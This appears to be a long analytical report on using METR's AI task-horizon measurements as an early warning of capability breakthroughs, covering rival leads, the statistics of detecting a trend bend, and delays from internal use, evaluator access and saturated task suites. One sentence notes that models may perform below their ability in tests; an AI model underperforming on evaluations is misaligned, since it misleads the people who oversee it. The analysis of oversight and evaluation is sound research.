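Decisive capability depends on the gap between rivals as well as on the leader's own ability. If two developers are on the same trend and the horizon doubles every *D* months, the developer that is *L* months ahead has a horizon 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as the other's. The table assumes the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and a horizon of 40 hours for the leader. The last column also assumes the slope of the success curve fitted earlier for GPT-5.

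| Rival's lag | Leader's horizon divided by rival's | Rival's horizon | Rival's success rate on 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 40 hours | 50% |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 22 hours | 39% |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 13 hours | 28% |

A horizon 1.8 times as long as a rival's gives a modest advantage on 40-hour tasks, where the leader's agents succeed half the time and the rival's succeed 39% of the time. Where failure has minor consequences, the rival can close much of that gap by running more attempts, except on tasks its agents always fail.

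Such a lead could still matter a great deal if the leader can use it to stop the rival from catching up. Suppose only the leader's agents can break into well-defended data centres. If the leader disables the rival's AI industry within three months, before the rival acquires the same ability, its temporary lead becomes a lasting one.

The lead matters much less if the capability takes longer to put to use than the lead lasts. If the leader's armed forces need 24 months to adopt a new system and the rival's need 18, a rival whose models are three months behind will have the system in service three months earlier. *AGI is not a milestone* makes a similar point about economic power. In May 2025 it estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6–12 months behind American ones in models, and described America's wider use of cloud computing and better workforce training as a more important advantage.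 A lead also helps little against resistance that does not depend on AI, such as missiles that a state can launch whatever happens to its networks.

As in cybersecurity, the lag of open-weight models gives a rough limit on how long a lead lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag on a common scale that combines many benchmarks, by finding the first publicly available closed model to match each of the best open models' scores. On 3 December, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If task horizons followed the same lags, the leading model's horizon would be about 1.8 times as long as Kimi's and 3.1 times as long as Ergo's.

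Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated from METR's data that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones in September, and that closed models' horizons were 1.74 times as long. This ratio assumes the 5.5-month doubling time that Mozilla calculated for closed models, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would raise it to 2.3 for the same lag. Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, doubling their horizons every 3.9 months. If the 3.9-month and 5.5-month doubling times held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Their faster pace may not last, though, because a follower can copy the leader's methods only until it draws level.

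None of these figures is the lag between two states, because either side may have stronger models that it has not released.

### More informative patterns

A growing lag between the first and second developer would be better evidence of a breakthrough than a steeper curve, because the lag should differ depending on whether a breakthrough is coming. If AI is a general-purpose technology whose methods spread easily, the second developer should keep catching up. A laboratory's lead should lengthen if it has found something that others cannot copy, or has automated research well before them. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a lead that has long been around three months grows to nine, and the analyst considers this 40% likely if a breakthrough is coming and 5% likely if not. The probability of a breakthrough then rises from 20% to 67%.

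Observers would have to measure the lead in months, because the ratio of the leader's horizon to a rival's can grow even when the lag between them stays the same. When horizons doubled every seven months, a three-month lag meant a ratio of 1.3. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same three-month lag means a ratio of 1.8.

The lag can also mislead because it grows between open releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later because no better open model had appeared. Comparing lags on release day avoids this problem. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Ergo was 175. These lags are too irregular to show a widening gap. Epoch AI's average lag since January 2026 is four months, compared with three in its earlier estimate, but a one-month difference is well within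 the variation among those models.

If the two leading laboratories are in the same country, a growing gap between them may reveal a breakthrough early, but observers can learn little from it about the balance between states. To judge that balance, they need to know how far the best developer in a rival state lags behind the leader.

Measuring how long armed forces take to put a new model into service would also be useful. Ding expects this to take years or decades, and Anthropic expects weeks. If several armed forces repeatedly went from a new model to routine use within a month or two, the historical comparison with electricity would be much weaker. Announcements and trials would not be enough to show this, since Ding thinks people have already overstated how far AI has been built into drones.

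Another test is whether defenders keep up with attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years and are freely available, yet they mainly helped defenders because software makers could run them on their own code first. If defenders keep repairing flaws faster than attackers exploit them, longer horizons would not necessarily make a rival less able to resist. If attackers using the newest models began to break in before defenders repaired the flaws, and kept doing so, that would be a more direct warning than any horizon. It might also come too late, since attackers would already be using the capability.

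### The cost of a false alarm

In the earlier example, a lasting doubling of the pace would occur in 14 out of every 100 comparable situations, and a breakthrough would be coming in six of those 14, or 43%. Whether a government should act on such a warning depends on the response it is considering. At 43%, a response is worthwhile if its benefit when the alarm is real is at least 1.3 times its cost when the alarm is false. If growth had only been steady, the benefit would have to be at least 3.3 times the cost. Repairing the software that runs a power grid could pass either test, because the work is useful even if no breakthrough comes. Those who expect a decisive weapon can reply that a country might be unable to recover from missing a real warning, which would justify expensive precautions at much lower probabilities.

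That reply is weaker when the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* considers deterrence by sabotage especially important if substantive evidence shows that an adversary is close to a decisive advantage. Misreading a horizon curve could therefore strengthen the case for sabotage when no adversary is close to one. The paper warns that such deterrence risks military escalation, and expects it to slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently. If AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining deterrent would be the threat of missile strikes.

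The indicator could also start a race. If a government saw a rival's horizons growing faster, it might conclude that the rival was close to a breakthrough and pay its own laboratories to buy more chips. Their horizons would then grow faster too, and the rival's analysts might draw the same conclusion about that government. Each side's response would look to the other like new evidence of danger, even if neither had found anything decisive. This would also make the indicator less informative. If racing raised the likelihood of a doubled pace without a breakthrough from 0.1 to 0.2, seeing a doubled pace would raise an analyst's probability of a breakthrough from 20% to only 27%, rather than the 43% an analyst would reach without correcting for the race.

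Some of these harms do not require a war. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that an unsubstantiated story about an AI arms race is already being used to justify the faster rollout of untested and unreliable military systems. A government that adopted such systems because of a false alarm could end up weaker. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about the powers a government would need at home to keep advanced AI from spreading. They think it would have to control open models, access to closed ones and eventually research, and that each measure would delay the spread by only a few months.

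The best trade policy depends partly on when AI is expected to become decisive. Ding argues that American limits on chip exports to China look better if AI will be decisive within two years. If it takes ten years or more, China has time to build its own advanced chip industry, and the limits may have encouraged it to do so.

Repeated alarms also lose credibility. Ding complains that transformative AI is always "two years away". He notes that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted it for 2026–2027, while the company's May 2026 paper points to 2028. A slip of a year or so is weak evidence that the prediction is wrong, especially as task horizons have grown faster than most forecasts. But officials who have already responded to one false alarm may want stronger evidence before they act on the next, and waiting for it would use up warning time.

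## How soon could a bend be told from noise?

If the pace of horizon growth doubled today, observers with good measurements would need about six months to have reason to suspect it, and by then the horizon would have grown tenfold. With noisier measurements, they would need about ten months. METR took longer than that to confirm the speed-up that began in 2024.

A bend is a lasting change in the doubling time, which appears as a change in the slope of the trend line on METR's logarithmic chart. A single model above the line is not a bend if later models return to the line, and neither is a one-time jump followed by growth at the old pace.

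### Four rival shapes

The table extends four possible curves from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in November 2026. The timing of the break, the 10% shrinkage and the ceiling are illustrative.

| Shape | Assumption | May 2027 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exponential | Doubling time stays at 3.6 months | 127 hours | 403 hours | 4,060 hours |
| Two exponentials with a break | Doubling time halves to 1.8 months immediately | 403 hours | 4,060 hours | 413,000 hours |
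| Faster than exponential | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 133 hours | 576 hours | 55,000 hours |
| Levelling off | S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 400 hours | 115 hours | 237 hours | 380 hours |

The sudden break stands out after six months. At that point, the other three curves are still within about a fifth of a doubling of each other, which is less than the usual error in a single horizon estimate. After two years, the highest of those three is more than 100 times the lowest. A gradual bend can therefore matter a great deal and still take much longer to detect than a sudden one.

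### The argument for faster-than-exponential growth

The 10% figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo. In a March 2025 comment, reposted in the forum thread *METR: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), he called the horizon trend probably the most important single piece of evidence about when AI would match people in all areas. He expected the trend to be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking perhaps 10% less calendar time than the one before. Successive doublings would take 3.6, 3.24, 2.92 months and so on. Infinitely many would fit into 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite in November 2029.

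*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* points out that if an AI could complete every task that human experts can, with at least a 50% success rate, its success rate would not fall below 50% at any task length. Its 50% horizon would then be infinite by definition. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially for such an AI to exist.

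This argument gives no date. The horizon could follow an exponential for years and depart from it only in the last few months. An infinite horizon also would not imply that the AI is arbitrarily capable, since it requires only human-level success on long tasks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers time horizons a poor tool for studying explosive growth because they can go to infinity without other measures of intelligence doing the same. So even a confirmed upward bend would not show an intelligence explosion without support from other measures.

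### What the data can distinguish

The exponential that METR preferred in 2025 explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. METR did not try to choose between more flexible curves, because it had only 11 frontier models and expected extra parameters to fit the noise. An S-shaped curve is especially hard to rule out because its early part looks like an exponential. METR writes in its explanation of its current method that small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings for such a curve.

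A good fit over six years is also weak evidence that the trend held in the final year. The horizon doubled almost 11 times between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a recent deviation of one doubling from the trend would hardly affect the overall fit.

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested the alternatives more formally using item-response theory, the method behind Epoch AI's capabilities index. He modeled each AI's ability as a function of its release date, using four different curves. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic to faster-than-exponential growth, and a power law to growth either slower or faster than exponential. The fourth curve levels off.

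All four fitted the TH1.1 data about equally well. Their forecasts differed:

| Curve for ability | 50% horizon reaches one month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | – |

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data barely changed the range of dates he had assumed at the start, so they contained almost no information about when, or whether, that would happen. He warns that all his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact.

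A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of these curves would probably not fit the earlier years. The researcher guessed that the straight line and a power law slightly faster than exponential would fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well. But he found a visible kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, which no single smooth curve captured well. He did not test two straight lines with a break between them, the shape that the kink suggests.

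Another year of data has not settled whether the trend is bending upward. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. Steady exponential growth at Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months would give about 37 hours a year later. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the result would be about 46 hours. METR's figure of roughly 40 hours lies between the two, and it comes from a different task suite.

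The evidence against levelling off is stronger. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and put its inflection point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best horizon at that time was between o3's 94 minutes and GPT-5's 138 minutes, so the implied ceiling was roughly three to five hours. Within two weeks of the paper's date, METR published an estimate of more than 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

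The curve had looked good partly because Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises the error in its logarithm. With their method, a ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5, though for GPT-2 it is an error by a factor of 300. The fit therefore depended mostly on a few recent models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their comparison with METR's curve unfair.

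Its other model treats the horizon as the product of two technologies, base models and training in step-by-step reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. In this account, progress in base models slowed after November 2024, but improvements in reasoning kept the horizon growing. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such curves can look exponential until the last technology matures. Their forecast stays close to METR's long-run exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. The actual horizon was above even the long-run exponential in November, so either reasoning had more room to improve than they estimated or something else is now driving its growth. But if growth does depend on a succession of technologies, we cannot tell from the past curve when that succession will end.

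### The arithmetic of detection

To detect a change of pace, an observer can fit a straight line to the models released since the suspected change and compare its slope with the old one. The standard error of the slope measures how far it would typically stray through chance alone:

*standard error = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²*

- *σ* is the scatter, the typical distance of a model from the trend line, in doublings.
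- *t* is a model's release date in years, and *t̄* is the average release date.
- Σ adds up the squared differences for all the models.

Suppose the scatter is half a doubling and the true pace rises from 3.3 to 6.7 doublings a year, so that the doubling time falls from 3.6 months to 1.8. Three evenly spaced models over three months have release dates 0.125 years before the average, at the average, and 0.125 years after it. The squares add up to 0.031 and the square root is 0.177, so

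*standard error = 0.5 / 0.177 ≈ 2.8 doublings a year*

The pace has risen by only 1.2 times this amount, which is too little to tell from noise. With four models over six months, the squares add up to 0.139, and

*standard error = 0.5 / 0.373 ≈ 1.3 doublings a year*

The rise is now about 2.5 standard errors, enough to suspect a change. In those six months the horizon has grown tenfold, or 3.3 doublings.

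Half a doubling is a reasonable guess for the standard deviation of the error in a well-measured model's estimated time horizon. METR's January note puts the usual error bars at about a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction, and a 95% interval extends about two standard deviations each way. The error is larger for models near the limit of what a task suite can measure. For example, Opus 4.6's interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly one doubling.

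| Models since the bend | Standard error, scatter of half a doubling | Standard error, scatter of one doubling | Growth in the horizon by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 3 months | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3-fold |
| 4 in 6 months | 1.3 | 2.7 | 10-fold |
| 6 in 10 months | 0.7 | 1.4 | 47-fold |

With the larger scatter, observers would need about ten months to become nearly as confident as they would be after six months with the smaller scatter. The horizon would have grown 47-fold by then, compared with tenfold after six months.

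These figures are optimistic. An observer who announces a bend whenever the new slope is two standard errors above the old one will raise a false alarm in about 2% of tests, and will miss a real doubling of the pace about 80% of the time after three months and about 30% of the time after six. Testing again after every release makes a false alarm more likely. The calculation also assumes that the observer knows the old pace and the scatter. Someone who had to estimate the scatter from the four new models alone would need a difference of more than four standard errors for similar confidence.

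### Errors that models share

The formula assumes that the models' errors are independent. Errors that lengthen every horizon by the same factor are harmless because they leave the slope unchanged.

Errors distort the slope when they affect the newest models more than the others. Suppose experts overestimate how long tasks take humans, and by a larger margin for longer tasks, so that each true doubling looks like 1.25 doublings. A steady pace of 3.3 doublings a year would then appear as 4.2. Testing more models would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it.

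### How long the 2024 speed-up took to confirm

METR raised the possibility of a speed-up in March 2025, in its first paper on horizons. It estimated that horizons doubled about every 104 days among models released in 2024, compared with every 212 days over the whole period since 2019. But the faster estimate was based on six models, released between May 2024 and February 2025, and METR judged the difference hard to distinguish from noise. It recommended change-point analysis, a family of statistical tests for whether and when a trend has changed.

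Those tests are stricter than the formula above because they allow for a date chosen after looking at the data. Even random scatter usually contains some starting point from which growth appears to accelerate. For the six release dates, the simple formula gives a standard error of about 0.8 doublings a year if the scatter is half a doubling. The apparent rise, from 1.7 to 3.5 doublings a year, is a little over two standard errors. With a scatter of one doubling, the rise is only a little over one standard error, and METR's caution was reasonable in either case.

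The doubt lasted through 2025. In August, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research measured faster growth but suspected it was a one-time jump. On 14 January 2026, Cotra still thought it was unclear whether the recent pace was faster than the long-run trend. Later that month, METR published TH1.1, which estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. The long-run figure of 196 days was well above that range.

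If the speed-up began around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, METR took about nine months to suspect it and 19 months to find good evidence for it. By then, the longest horizon on TH1.1's tasks had grown from about five minutes for GPT-4o to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, a factor of 64.

The passage of time alone did not confirm the bend. On the original suite, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which still included the long-run rate. Changing the tasks shifted the estimate, so a strict observer could have doubted the bend until Opus 4.6 appeared in February. The doubling of pace at Anthropic was no quicker to establish. METR published its estimate 13 months after the change, and its range for the speedup was 1.3 to 3 times.

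### False bends

A new task suite can make the trend appear to bend when it hasn't. In the example with four models over six months, suppose the pace has not changed but METR measures the last two models on a new suite that gives horizons twice as long as the old one would. The fitted slope rises by 2.4 doublings a year, nearly three quarters of the rise that a true doubling of the pace would cause. METR can guard against this by running older models on the new tasks, as it did with TH1.1.

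A cluster of releases can make progress look faster than it is. The chart uses release dates, which depend on commercial decisions and safety checks as well as technical progress. If a laboratory makes two models 3.6 months apart but delays the first and releases them 1.8 months apart, the pace appears to have doubled. Several laboratories may also release models in the same month after adopting the same new training method. Because their improvements share a cause, those models provide less evidence of a bend than the same number of independent improvements would.

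A single model can substantially change the estimated doubling time. In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the latest leading model on METR's chart. Its horizon in the original suite's final data was 173 minutes, compared with 94 for o3 seven months earlier. That is a doubling every eight months, so an observer might have concluded that the speed-up was over. In December, METR added Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released within a week of the OpenAI model. Its horizon was 289 minutes, which shortened the doubling time since o3 to four and a half months.

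Such effects distort the fitted trend more when the record is short. If a record has three models over three months and the last model's measured time horizon is twice as long as it should be, the fitted slope rises by four doublings a year. That is more than it would rise if the pace had really doubled.

### Ways to detect a bend sooner

The length of the record matters more than the number of models in it. Over six months, testing seven models instead of four only lowers the standard error from 1.3 to 1.1 doublings a year. METR could still fill some gaps, since its May 2026 list of recent models without a horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

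Repeated runs help even less, because an agent usually gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If the results of any two runs on the same task had a correlation of 0.8, running each task 60 times instead of METR's usual six would reduce the standard error by only 2%. New long tasks with measured human times would help much more. If they cut the scatter from one doubling to half a doubling, the bend in the example above could be detected about four months sooner.

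Observers could also make better use of the old trend. The slope test fits a fresh line to the new models without using their distance above the old line. If the observer knows when the bend began and assumes that the new line starts where the old one ended, the standard error after six months falls from 1.3 to 0.8. But a one-time jump would then look like a bend. Four models that each lie one doubling above an unchanged trend would add 2.6 doublings a year to the estimate.

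Using several independent measures would save the most time. If four measures each had a scatter of half a doubling, their average would have a scatter of a quarter of a doubling. The standard error after three months would then be 1.4, so observers could suspect a doubled pace when the horizon had grown threefold instead of tenfold. Candidates include the capabilities index, cyber horizons and success rates on real work, each compared with its own past trend.

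In practice the gain would be smaller, because an unusually good AI model is likely to be above trend on all the measures. Different measures can still expose errors in the scale. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting their statistical model's estimate of each AI's ability without converting it into hours. So far, those estimates follow METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling. If horizons on longer tasks suddenly rose faster while estimated ability stayed on its old trend, the likely cause would be another flat stretch in the difficulty curve.

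## Would the measurement reach outsiders before the capability was in use?

The measurement would probably not reach outsiders before the capability was in use. A laboratory can put a new model to work as soon as training ends, whereas METR adds a model to its chart only once the model is public. This delay comes on top of the six to ten months that observers need to tell a doubled pace from noise, so people who rely on the chart would recognise the change about 7.5 to 18 months after it began.

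### From a trained model to the chart

Anthropic had a working version of Claude Mythos 5.2 for at least 47 days before the public could read METR's assessment of it. METR recorded its observations of an early version on 23 September 2026 and published them on 9 November, the day Anthropic released the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model helped the company's engineers with otherwise infeasible software migrations during pre-release testing. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, task horizons grow by about a third in 47 days.

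Outside evaluators may get access during this period, but not for long. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and the same with Claude Opus 5.5. A full horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. In theory the thousand or so runs could finish in a day, but METR says that the testing software often breaks and some tasks need repairs. For an unreleased model, METR also has to set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's interface.

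METR used five tasks in its ten days with Opus 5.5. For Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with an employee. An assessment like this might detect a large jump in capability, but it doesn't produce a task-horizon estimate.

The developer may then review the text. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR wrote about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, although METR approved the final wording.

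METR's log gives the date on which each model joined the chart. For six models from the winter of 2025–26 and the following spring, the delay after release varied widely:

| Model | Released or announced | Added to the chart | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
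| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 31 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |

The median delay after a model's release is four weeks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had no delay because METR tested it before release under a confidentiality agreement. Early access can remove the delay, but it gives the developer a say in what METR publishes.

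METR gives priority to evaluations that people use to assess the risks of autonomous AI, so it may never estimate a time horizon for some models. GPT-5.5 still had no estimate in August 2026, so the chart omitted one of the two models whose unexpectedly good results on AISI's cyber tasks that spring suggested a possible jump in capability.

### The 16-hour ceiling

When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on TH1.1. The suite, which METR (2026) had introduced only in January, has just 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more.

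Suppose all 31 tasks took exactly eight hours, and success fell with task length as steeply as in the earlier GPT-5 example. A model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 20 of them, and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 23. Chance alone typically shifts the count by two or three tasks, so a doubling of the horizon could easily go unnoticed. Each shorter task adds even less information, because both models would nearly always complete it.

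METR anticipated the problem and was already building longer tasks in November 2025, because frontier models could complete many of those in the original suite (METR, 2025). METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, calls TH1.1 "nearly saturated" within weeks of its introduction. In June, METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks to put an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5 by testing alone. Kinniment and colleagues published the first results from TH2 on 20 November, a year after METR had reported working on longer tasks and 196 days after the May warning.

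During those 196 days, the chart could still have shown a weaker developer catching up, since its models would have been below the ceiling. It could also have shown a severe setback, if successive new models had scored well under 16 hours. But it could not have distinguished between the possibilities that matter most for a warning. Starting from 16 hours on 8 May, the horizon would have reached 32 hours by 20 November at the long-run pace, 55 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and about 190 hours with a doubling time of 1.8 months. METR would have had to describe all three as "at least 16 hours".

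Researchers could later run the older models on TH2 to fill in the missing months. This would help them date a bend in the trend, but the time in which someone might have responded to it would already have passed.

### Why longer tasks take so long to build

A week-long task needs clear instructions, a reliable scoring program and no easy way to cheat. METR also has to find people who can finish it. Only about half of the human attempts at longer tasks in the original suite succeeded, so getting four successful timings might take eight attempts. For a 40-hour task, that would mean 320 hours of paid work and a cost of $16,000–32,000, double the earlier estimate. Thirty such tasks would take nearly five years of full-time work and cost up to about a million dollars.

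More money would not remove the delay. METR can hire eight people to attempt a task at the same time, but timing them on a year-long task still takes a year, and horizons currently grow tenfold in that period. Getting estimates from experts is much faster, which is one reason to use them for long tasks despite their errors.

If a suite takes a year to build, then at the current pace its designers need tasks about ten times as long as today's best horizon just to match the best models when the suite is ready. If the pace doubled on the day they started, they would need tasks 100 times as long. An acceleration would therefore make a new suite obsolete sooner, and the chart would be most likely to reach the longest horizon it can measure when observers most needed it.

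### Models and findings that stay inside

The TH2 results cover only public models, which may not be the strongest. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The report draws on more than two dozen sources but gives no task horizons, so it doesn't show how many months ahead the unreleased models are.

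OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, which would lengthen the period of internal use even if every model was eventually released. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A rival state would not be safe from an internal model either, since a laboratory or its government could use the model against that state without releasing it.

Outsiders hear about some of what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. These results are strong evidence of ability, but companies choose which successes to announce, and fitting a success curve also requires data on failures.

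If laboratories stopped releasing their best models, the public trend would flatten while the internal one continued. In the earlier example, a slowdown lowered an analyst's probability of a breakthrough from 20% to 6%, because a slowdown was four times as likely if no breakthrough was coming. But if laboratories would probably withhold their models as a breakthrough approached, an apparent slowdown might be equally likely whether or not one was coming. The analyst's probability would then stay at 20%, and the chart would provide much less reassurance.

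Models may also do less in a test than they are capable of, as METR acknowledges, which would make their measured horizons too short.

Company reports can cover internal models, but outside checks of those reports have been slow. METR (2026) published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate and, on that evidence alone, would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed because of what had emerged since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. The absence of such reports would not be evidence about a model that only its developer could use.

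The next report took longer to check. On 5 November, METR said that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The delay was 113 days, slightly longer than the horizon takes to double. In the meantime, the public had only the company's August statement that the speed-up was below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

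### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Embedded evaluators can study a model and report on it before its release. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

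Bot Mutiny reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for METR's first assessment there. METR published its conclusions a week later, four days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. The assessment discussed an early version of that model under the name "Model 3 Early". METR's separate summary of the same version, based on ordinary access, had been ready since September but came out only with the release.

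Four days is a small gain. More importantly, METR could have published its overall conclusion even if Anthropic had never released the model. Embedded staff can also look for a bend in internal data, as METR did at Anthropic, without waiting for a new model to complete a set of long tasks.

Outside evaluators' right to publish has limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can redact non-public information. METR may disclose that redactions occurred and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence, saying it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. OpenAI can also redact confidential information, and it can ask evaluators to delay publication.

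These terms are workable for a simple alarm. A government could learn within days that evaluators believe the rate of progress has doubled, and could start minor precautions. It would have more trouble justifying drastic measures, because it could not check the evaluators' reasoning or ask other experts to do so. This conflict between confidentiality and outside checking is likely to be worst when a new training method causes a bend in the trend, because the best evidence for the bend might also be what competitors want to know.

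Developers could also publish internal measurements. OpenAI recently released data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A laboratory can calculate it during training, long before anyone can test the finished model on week-long tasks. But early data may be hard to interpret. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's perplexity figures depart from their earlier trend, while Epoch AI's capabilities index and another index, MCI, do not. As a possible explanation, METR suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how much they benefit from producing more text as they work. This is only a hypothesis, so observers still cannot tell whether the change in perplexity is an early sign of a change in the trend for useful ability.

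### From the start of a bend to a response

The table adds up the delays after the doubling time halves from 3.6 months to 1.8. The time needed to identify the bend comes from the earlier calculation, the period of internal use comes from Mythos 5.2, and the longer waits for publication come from Gemini 3 Pro and the gap before TH2.

| How the public finds out | Telling the bend from noise | Internal use before release | Wait for publication | Total | Growth in the horizon by then |
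|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators report on internal models | 6 months | – | 1 week | about 6 months | 11-fold |
| METR tests each model before release | 6 months | 1.5 months | none | 7.5 months | 18-fold |
| METR tests after release, with noisier measurements | 10 months | 1.5 months | 2.5 months | 14 months | 220-fold |
| The same, but the suite has reached its ceiling | 10 months | 1.5 months | 6.5 months | 18 months | 1,000-fold |

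The growth figures in the last two rows show how late the warning would be, but they should not be taken literally. A 1,000-fold increase would take a 40-hour horizon to 20 working years, and few single tasks are that long.

Past delays suggest that even the first row of the table is optimistic. METR reported the doubled pace at Anthropic 13 months after it began, largely because METR's embedded staff arrived ten months into the change. Confirming the 2024 speed-up took 19 months, about as long as the slowest case in the table. Evaluators who are already in place might report the next change sooner, if the laboratory produces enough models or internal data to show a trend.

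Suppose a decisive cyber capability becomes usable inside a laboratory 18 months after the bend begins. Embedded evaluators would give a rival about 12 months' warning, and testing before release would give 10.5 months. Either would be enough for the state in the opening example, which needed nine months to harden its power grid and command networks. Testing after release would give only four months. If the suite had reached its ceiling, the warning would arrive on the day the capability became usable.

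Legislation may take longer than any of these warning times. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the current pace, a 40-hour horizon would double five times in that period, to 1,280 hours. At twice that pace, it would double ten times.

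If Congress passed such a law only after a public alarm, most of its measures would start at least two years after the bend began, even with embedded evaluators. If Congress acted beforehand, government evaluators could already be inside the companies when the pace changed, and officials could learn of the change without waiting for a release or a published report.
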